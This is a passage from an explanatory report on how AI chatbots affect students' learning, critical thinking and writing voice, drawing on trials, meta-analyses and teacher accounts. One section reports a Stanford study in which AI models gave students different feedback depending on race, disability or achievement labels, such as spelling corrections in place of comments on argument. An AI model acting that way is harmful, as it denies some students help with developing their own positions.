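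Experiments that randomly steer people towards one kind of use avoid this problem. Contractor and Reyes found six, in which everyone had the same AI but some got a tutor version, written advice or a requirement to take notes. In four of them, the steered learners did better on later tests, by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations, so steering seems to help more often than not. But in Nottingham, written advice made students paste in fewer questions without raising their exam scores, and in Munich, the tutor was no better than plain ChatGPT.

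### Longer studies

Most trials last a few hours or weeks, so they cannot show what years of AI use do to a student. One of the longest, reported by Chung, Zhang and colleagues in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, followed 770 high-school students in a programming course in Taipei for five months. All had an AI tutor that avoided giving answers until a student had made a real effort. For a random half, software also chose how hard each next problem would be, based on their code and their conversations with the tutor. The others worked through a fixed sequence of problems from easy to hard.

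On a written exam without AI, the first group scored 0.15 standard deviations higher. This is much better evidence for letting software choose exercises than Alpha School has offered, but it does not show whether the AI tutor helped, since both groups had it. The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, reports that all the students had volunteered and those new to the programming language gained more than those with experience.

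*Faster Completion, Less Learning*, a working paper from June 2026, provides evidence on ordinary, unsupervised AI use over several years. It uses ten years of records from an online tutoring program, covering 3.2 million interactions. *PAUSE* (2026), a paper on cognitive offloading, summarises the study and reports that the time students spent on problems AI can easily solve fell sharply after ChatGPT's release. Students also did worse on such material in later supervised tests.

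This was not an experiment, and much else changed in schools over those ten years. But FutureEd, a think tank at Georgetown University, reports that students took as long as before on word problems when supervised. If they had become faster at word problems, they would have been faster under supervision too. The most likely explanation is that many of them had AI do the work at home.

Saving time is the main reason to use AI for homework, but most trials hold study time roughly constant. At Middlebury, everyone had 35 minutes, and students with AI spent more of that time reading and searching and less of it writing. At home, they might have stopped after ten minutes. In another study that Contractor and Reyes describe, AI lowered Chinese secondary students' exam scores mostly among those who finished their homework fastest. Students who used AI but spent as long on homework as their classmates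 scored equally well on exams.

### Why larger reviews can mislead

Several meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies into one estimate, have reported much larger benefits from ChatGPT than the 0.19 standard deviations in the 14 trials. The most widely quoted, from May 2025, covered 51 studies and estimated the effect on students' performance at 0.867 standard deviations, according to Oregon State University's *AI in education*. Its publisher, Springer Nature, retracted it in April 2026 because of discrepancies in the analysis, as Computing's *Publisher withdraws study claiming ChatGPT boosts learning* reports. The National Education Policy Center at the University of Colorado quotes the journal as saying the problems undermined its confidence in the conclusions.

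Another meta-analysis, of 69 experiments from 2022 to 2024, still stands. University of Maine at Presque Isle's *Does ChatGPT enhance student learning?* summarises its findings as better academic performance, less mental effort and a greater tendency towards higher-order thinking. But critics object that most of the studies did not measure learning. Briefly's *How AI Impacts Academic Thinking, Writing and Learning* lists their complaints: many studies scored work that students did with ChatGPT, relied on students' own reports or tested them during the intervention. Some compared ChatGPT with human tutoring, others compared it with no help, and one comparison involved video games.

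The Turkish experiment shows how much the choice of test matters. The plain chatbot raised practice scores by about 0.48 standard deviations but lowered exam scores by 0.19. A meta-analysis that records the practice result as "academic performance" counts a harmful result as a large benefit. The reported drop in mental effort is also ambiguous. It could mean that the AI helpfully explained a confusing text or that the student stopped thinking about it.

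### Does AI weaken critical thinking?

The 14 trials tested subject knowledge and skills, not critical thinking, so they do not show whether a student who has relied on AI for a year becomes worse at spotting a weak argument.

The second Middlebury essay, which students wrote without AI, may come closest to showing how AI help affects their own reasoning. The essays asked students to analyse and compare, for example to decide which of several barriers to carbon capture matters most and defend the choice with evidence. A week after having access to AI, students wrote essays that graders rated 0.24 standard deviations higher (p = 0.083), with the clearest gain in the use of evidence. This result shows no sign of harm, but a student who remembers more about carbon capture can also argue better about it, so the essay does not measure reasoning separately from knowledge.

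A much more famous study from 2025 points the other way. Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab used electrodes on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG) to record people's brain activity as they wrote essays. Those who used ChatGPT showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble recalling what they had written. Some effects persisted when they later wrote without AI. The researchers called this "cognitive debt".

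In *Comment on*, a critique of the study, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) raised concerns about its small sample of 54 participants and about whether others could reproduce the analysis. They also questioned how the team had analysed the EEG data, found inconsistencies in the reported results and thought the paper left too much of the procedure unclear. Even a flawless EEG recording would be limited evidence about reasoning, because someone who lets ChatGPT write will naturally show less of the brain activity that goes with writing. To show that participants' reasoning had become worse, the researchers would have had to test it. The trouble with recall is easier to interpret, because people remember little of a text they did not compose.

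Surveys can reach more people but cannot establish causes. In Michael Gerlich's survey of 666 people at a single point in time, which *PAUSE* also summarises, those who used AI tools more scored lower on critical thinking, especially younger people. Cognitive offloading statistically accounted for part of the link. AI may have weakened their thinking, but people who dislike mental effort may also be quicker to turn to AI, and young people may differ from older ones in both AI use and critical thinking for other reasons.

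Students can also learn critical thinking to help them use AI well. OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026) describes an experiment with Bocconi University in Milan, in which more than 1,000 students worked on a realistic assignment. Access to ChatGPT made their work better and more coherent, while an exercise in causal reasoning broadened their thinking. This suggests a chatbot does not replace such training. But the main results concern the quality of the students' work, not how they reasoned later without AI, and OpenAI has an interest in the findings.

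Microsoft, which also sells AI to schools, is more cautious. *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025), its review of research, warns that general-purpose chatbots can harm critical thinking if students use them without guidance or guardrails. Microsoft has little reason to exaggerate this risk, though the review relies on the same early research.

In its *Digital Education Outlook 2026*, published in January, the OECD similarly concluded that doing a task well with generative AI does not automatically lead to learning, and that tools designed for teaching are more promising than general chatbots. Its main concern is "metacognitive laziness", in which students leave the planning and checking of their own learning to the AI. The OECD's *How to effectively use generative AI in education* (2026) adds that students who no longer struggle with difficult work can lose stamina, attention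 and perseverance.

The first of these conclusions is well supported, but the OECD's report should not count as separate confirmation of the Turkish figures. Tremolada notes in *Ai goes into the classroom and makes maths grades soar* that the report cites an experiment with a 48% gain and a 17% loss, which are those same figures. The report also predates the Middlebury results, which show that an ordinary chatbot can help students learn, at least under supervision. The warnings about stamina and attention go beyond the trial evidence, since even the experiments on giving up lasted only about 15 minutes.

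### What a teacher can control

Teachers can decide when students may use AI, but the evidence is mixed on whether students should work alone first. In a Berlin experiment with 334 university students, those who could use an AI tutor throughout a reading session scored 0.34 standard deviations higher on an unaided exam than those with only the textbook. For students who had to read alone for ten minutes first, the gain was 0.13, too small to distinguish from zero. With a difficult text, early explanations may help more than a period of confusion. Practice exercises are different because their purpose is to make students attempt the work themselves. For reading, the best compromise may be to keep students active while they use AI. In one of the six steering experiments, secondary students who had to take notes while they read with AI did better later than those who used AI without taking notes.

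A teacher can also limit what the AI reveals. The Turkish tutor shows that this can prevent harm, but teachers had to write solutions and common mistakes for 57 problems, and a teacher and an assistant watched to make sure students opened nothing else. At home, a student who tires of hints can get the full answer from another chatbot in seconds. Guardrails are therefore most useful in supervised lessons. For homework, it may help more to give no marks for correct answers, which removes one reason to copy them, though none of these trials tested that change on its own.

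Whatever AI use she allows, she needs to test students without it afterwards, because homework marks and students' own impressions can both be wrong. The test can be simple. In *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026), researchers gave programming students a short lesson on using AI to learn, then added an extra-credit question to the paper-based final exam about six weeks later. The delay matters because success during practice may not carry over to later tests. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (2026), Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues required students to get several mathematics problems right in a row. More students reached that target, but the requirement alone did not improve their results on later tests. Adding an AI tutor brought small and uncertain gains, mostly on the material they had practised.

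A teacher can use a ten-minute quiz on paper to find out that a student who got nine out of ten at home can solve only three alone, but not to find out whether the chatbot helps or harms her classes in general. If she compared two classes of 30, one with AI and one without, chance alone could easily produce a gap of half a standard deviation, more than twice the harm in Turkey. Reliably detecting an effect as small as the one in Turkey would take more than 400 students in each group. A school district or ministry that buys a chatbot for thousands of students can run a comparison that large, and it should do so rather than leave each teacher to work out the effects from her own quizzes.

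## What AI help does to students' own voice in writing

A mathematics quiz taken without AI can show whether a student can still solve the problems. Essays are harder to judge this way, because two good answers to the same question can differ in almost everything, and a teacher often sets an essay to find out what each student thinks. In the MIT essay study, people who wrote with ChatGPT felt the least ownership of their text, but such feelings are hard to compare. A student's voice is easier to define by four choices that a reader can check: her subject, her position on it, her evidence and her wording.

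AI can change one part of a student's writing, such as the wording, evidence or topic, and leave the rest alone. Suppose a class has to propose an improvement to their town. One student argues for a later last bus and describes walking home in the rain from her job at a bakery. A spell-checker changes only her wording. If she replaces the walk with national transport statistics on a chatbot's advice, her evidence changes. If she had asked the chatbot for a topic, she might never have written about buses.

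Researchers at the University of East Anglia compared essays by 145 students with essays by ChatGPT. The students asked more questions and made more personal comments, while ChatGPT's essays were coherent and grammatical but impersonal, according to Dagens' *Are ChatGPT or students better at writing?* This suggests what a reader loses when a student hands in a chatbot's essay, but it doesn't show what happens when students write their own essays and take some advice from AI.

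### How researchers measure homogenization

Homogenization means that texts by different writers become more alike. To measure it, researchers usually have a language model convert each essay into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that essays with similar content and style get similar lists. They then compare two lists, *a* and *b*, by their cosine similarity:

similarity = Σ aᵢbᵢ ÷ (√Σ aᵢ² × √Σ bᵢ²)

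The result is 1 if the lists have the same proportions and 0 if they have nothing in common. Counting sentences gives a simple version. Suppose two students argue against a ban on phones at school. Ana writes three sentences about missing the last bus, Ben writes three about the app that monitors his brother's diabetes, and each writes one about distraction in class. The table counts their sentences on the bus, diabetes and distraction, in that order:

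| Version | Ana | Ben | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 3, 0, 1 | 0, 3, 1 | 0.10 |
| AI adds two sentences on distraction | 3, 0, 3 | 0, 3, 3 | 0.50 |
| The same two sentences replace two personal ones | 1, 0, 3 | 0, 1, 3 | 0.90 |

In the second row, both essays may well be better, since each now answers the main argument for the ban and neither student has lost anything. The essays are also much more alike, because both students got the same good advice. A teacher who taught the whole class to answer objections would have a similar effect. In the third row, the students have given up most of their own evidence. Greater similarity can therefore mean that students have learned the same thing or that they have stopped using what only they know, and someone has to read the essays to find out which.

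A 2024 experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser made this pattern widely known. Some writers could get ideas for a very short story from AI. Readers judged their stories more creative and better written, especially those by less creative writers, but the stories resembled each other more than stories written without AI. The participants were adults recruited online, and they wrote fiction, so the results may not apply to school essays.

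### Indian and American writers with the same autocomplete

*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) tested suggestions that appear while a person types. The researchers recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States through a website for paid online work. Participants averaged well over 30 years old and were not recruited as students. Each wrote at least 50 words in English about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, plus an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. A randomly chosen group saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o, which they could accept with one key.

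The average similarity between an Indian and an American text on the same topic rose from 0.48 without AI to 0.54 with it. This is a rise of 0.44 standard deviations, enough to move a typical pair from the 50th to about the 67th percentile. Texts also became more alike within each country, by 0.26 standard deviations in India and 0.33 in the United States. AI moved Indian texts further towards the Americans' unaided style (0.22 standard deviations) than it moved American texts towards the Indians' (0.12).

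The researchers also trained software to predict a writer's country. It was right for 90.6% of texts written without AI and 83.5% of those written with it. For the emails alone, which mention no national dishes or festivals, it was right for 82.9% of those written without AI and 60% of those written with it. Always answering "India" would have been right for 55% of the emails written with AI, so the software could detect little difference between countries in them.

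The reported certainty is too high, because the main test treats nearly 7,000 pairs of texts as independent observations although only 118 people wrote them. But the texts do show what changed. An Indian participant writing about Diwali without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps, while another, using AI, wrote of family gatherings and "happiness and warmth". One participant writing without AI described Malabar biryani with nutmeg, lemon pickle and date chutney, while an AI-assisted text about biryani mentioned "rich flavors and spices". The AI-assisted texts kept their Indian subjects, but their supporting details and wording were less specific.

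The evidence that AI changed what people wrote about is weaker. The first food it suggested was always pizza or sushi, and sushi appeared in three Indian texts written with AI and none written without it. The first festival it suggested was always Christmas, but the share of Indians who wrote about Christmas hardly differed, at 13.9% with AI and 12.5% without. Most people ignored a suggestion that didn't fit and kept typing.

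Unlike someone using autocomplete, a student with a chatbot can tell it how she celebrates Diwali, or ask it to criticise her draft without rewriting it. She can also accept a whole essay from it, which nobody in this experiment could do.

### Are AI comments as good as a teacher's?

Comments on a draft leave the writing to the student, so they might seem safer for her voice than suggested sentences. Liu and Shi (2026), in *As effective as the teacher, but less motivating*, which appeared on 30 October, randomly assigned 312 undergraduates to comments from AI, comments from a teacher or no real comments. The students wrote about 400 words on whether universities should make everyone take a course in AI. A week later they read their comments and had 40 minutes to revise. These are the results for the 287 students in the analysis:

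| Comments from | Revised essay, out of 100 (adjusted for first draft, grades and gender) | Stated motivation, 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 54.7 | 4.90 |
| Teacher | 54.6 | 5.16 |
| Nobody | 48.3 | 4.61 |

Liu and Shi decided in advance to treat a gap of less than 0.35 standard deviations, about 3.7 points, as too small to matter. The likely range for the true gap fell inside that limit, so the AI and the teacher were equivalent by this standard, though they would not have been under a limit of 0.25 standard deviations. The teacher spent about 15 minutes on each essay, or roughly 25 hours for the group, which few teachers could repeat for every assignment.

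However, the revised essays scored lower than the first drafts in all three groups, by about 13 points without comments and about 7 with them. The students revised at the end of a long session, and their course credit did not depend on the result. The comments therefore limited the decline, but the experiment can't show that they would improve an essay a student cared about.

Motivation differed by 0.31 standard deviations between students who received the teacher's comments and those who received the AI's. Students who received the teacher's comments agreed more that someone cared about their writing, and this statistically accounted for the gap. But Liu and Shi asked about caring and motivation in the same questionnaire, so students may have felt more cared for because they enjoyed the task. The students also knew who had written their comments.

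In *Teacher, peer, or AI* (Weidlich, 2025), students who didn't know the source of their feedback rated the teacher's comments as less fair and harder to accept. Yet the teacher's comments led to the largest improvements and the AI's to the smallest. Students may therefore like a teacher's comments partly because they know a teacher wrote them, and comments they dislike can still help. *Generative AI offers more, but students revise less* (Farrokhnia and colleagues, 2026) found that AI gave better comments than a teacher, but these did not lead to better revisions. According to Hargis, in *AI vs Teacher Feedback*, the study had 70 graduate students in three groups, too few to detect modest differences.

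The Michigan trial, in which teaching assistants checked AI suggestions before students saw them, had a better result. Every student received AI-assisted comments on some assignments and unassisted comments on others, and students revised better after the AI-assisted ones. The University of Michigan reports that the researchers also judged the AI-assisted comments better at giving hints instead of answers. This matters for voice because a hint leaves students to find their own evidence and words.

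None of these scores shows whose argument the final essay contains. Liu and Shi's raters gave points for thesis, organisation, evidence and language. A student who replaced her own argument with a stronger one from the comments would have gained points, whether the comments came from AI or the teacher.

### When the comments depend on who the student is

Comments can also steer students towards different kinds of revision. Three Stanford researchers had four AI models comment on 600 persuasive essays by eighth-graders, then submitted the same essays again with labels describing the writer. In an example from Sparks (2026), *AI Changes Its Feedback on Students' Writing When It Knows Their Race*, a student labelled as high-achieving was told to consider counterarguments, while one labelled as struggling got spelling corrections and a rewritten sentence for the same text.

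AI gave more grammar corrections on essays labelled as by Hispanic students or English learners, and more comments on argument and evidence on those labelled as by White students, according to Fox News' *Study finds more AI praise for Black students, softer treatment of females*. Essays labelled as by students with a learning disability received more praise and less criticism. A teacher might reasonably simplify comments for a particular child, but a child who gets comments only on spelling gets no help in developing a position.

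The researchers examined the comments but did not examine what students did with them, and the models are now old. As a precaution, a teacher can still leave out the label and describe the help she wants, such as "comment on the evidence in short sentences".

### Comments that students read as absence

Claudia Muellauer, who teaches at an international school in Austria, describes handing back essays and hearing a student say that the corrections looked like ChatGPT's. She had used ChatGPT, though not to save time. She gave it detailed instructions, deleted irrelevant comments, added encouragement and rewrote passages herself, which turned five minutes of marking into 15 or 20. Her students told her they wanted her to read their work. They took the AI as a sign of her "absence", and many ignored the comments.

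Her account, reported in Avvenire's *Gli studenti non vogliono compiti corretti dall'intelligenza artificiale* (2026), is one of 26 essays in the UNESCO collection *The algorithm in the room*. Explaining her method to the class helped only partly, even though some students admitted using AI for their own ideas and drafts. The students missed signs of her attention, such as an underlined phrase or a handwritten note in the margin.

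In Edutopia's *A Case for Human Evaluation of Student Work* (2026), a teacher promises students never to use AI to evaluate their writing, and believes that having a human reader makes them more willing to do the hard work. But writing comments for almost 200 students can take weeks, so the teacher sometimes gives only rubric scores, or teaches a lesson on problems that many essays share.

Other students react differently. Swanson's student was grateful for an AI comment that he thought his teacher had written. The 14 final-year business students in *Exploring student perspectives on AI-generated feedback using a Socratic method chatbot* (Nahar, 2025) found a chatbot's questions about their drafts useful but still preferred their tutor's comments. According to Meltzer's *AI tools might help teachers. Students?*, a Stanford review of 52 studies found that students sometimes consider AI comments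 clearer and more motivating than a teacher's, but the evidence on learning was mixed. Muellauer's experience gives teachers a reason to ask their own classes, but it doesn't show how students in general respond.

### Help for second-language and hesitant writers

A student who writes "I am agree with the ban" has a position, and software that changes this to "I agree" helps her state it. If she spends most of her effort on grammar, this help may also free time for the argument. Help with wording can therefore strengthen a student's voice, as long as she can tell whether the new sentence still means what she intended.

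The largest of these experiments with school students supports a modest benefit. *Using LLMs to bring evidence-based feedback into the classroom* describes 459 upper secondary students who wrote an argumentative essay in English as a foreign language. Those who revised with comments from GPT-3.5 improved their essays by 0.19 standard deviations more than those who revised without comments, and their motivation was 0.36 standard deviations higher. Software scored the improvement, so part of it could reflect a style that such software rewards. Comparing AI comments with no comments is also fair only where the teacher has no time to write any.

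In the autocomplete experiment, Indian participants finished 35% faster with AI and used a more varied vocabulary. Agarwal and colleagues treat this greater variety as homogenization because it brought the Indians level with the Americans. A student trying to widen her English vocabulary might call it progress. AI did not significantly reduce grammatical errors in the Indian texts, so correct grammar does not explain the convergence. Nearly all the Indian participants already spoke English, so the experiment cannot show how much AI helps someone who struggles to write a sentence in English.

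Researchers could test whether AI helps students say what they mean by asking each student to explain her point aloud, in her strongest language, before she writes. Readers who don't know which essays involved AI would then judge how much of that point each essay conveys. Essay scores cannot measure this, because a fluent essay may make a different point from the one the student explained.

### Writing to avoid a false accusation

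Students who fear an AI detector have a reason to change their wording even if they never use AI. Because detectors tend to flag predictable text, a second-language writer might replace a plain sentence with an idiom she only partly understands. The Michigan student whose clinicians linked her formal tone and careful structure to her conditions would have to write less carefully to reduce suspicion. Others might add personal remarks and rhetorical questions to look human, which would make their essays seem more individual without expressing anything they wanted to say.

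Some students change their style because they worry about AI detectors, but individual accounts cannot show how many. Researchers can estimate the number with a survey only if they ask what students changed, since a student who worries about detectors may still write as before. Even then, students may misremember or not want to admit it. The most direct test would be to tell a random half of a class that a detector will check their essays, then compare sentence length, vocabulary and personal detail in the two halves. A school can already reduce the incentive to change style by promising that a detector score alone will never start a misconduct case.

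### Assignments that keep the student's choices visible

Agarwal and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o's suggestions became more Indian once the writer had supplied some Indian context, but in the Diwali texts, choosing an Indian festival did not stop the details from becoming generic. This suggests protecting students' own details first. Before students open a chatbot, a teacher could ask each of them to write down her position and four details she wants to use, such as the walk home from the bakery, and to hand in this list with the essay. If only one of the four details appears in the essay, the teacher can ask why. The student may have found the other three irrelevant, or she may have preferred the chatbot's version because it sounded more like an essay.

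Another essay in the UNESCO collection describes a student who, before chatbots, spent a month reading to settle on a research question about whether listening to Mozart improves thinking. AI could have supplied a question in minutes, but she would have missed the disagreements between sources that led her to a more careful conclusion. A teacher can reward this reading by giving credit for a short note on two sources that disagree and which one the student finds more convincing.

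During revision, students could ask the chatbot only for questions, as Nahar's did, and record which advice they rejected. Rejected suggestions are good evidence of a student's judgement, which is hard to see in a polished final draft. The teachers in the US Midwest focus groups also wanted drafts and revisions to be visible.

The evidence for these designs is mostly indirect: the autocomplete experiment, small groups of students, teachers' experience, and trials in which steering students towards more active use of AI often improved their later unaided work. A school with several parallel classes could test the list of particulars by randomly choosing which classes use it. Readers who don't know which class each essay came from would count the details that only its writer could have supplied. A month later, all the students would write another essay without AI or a list.
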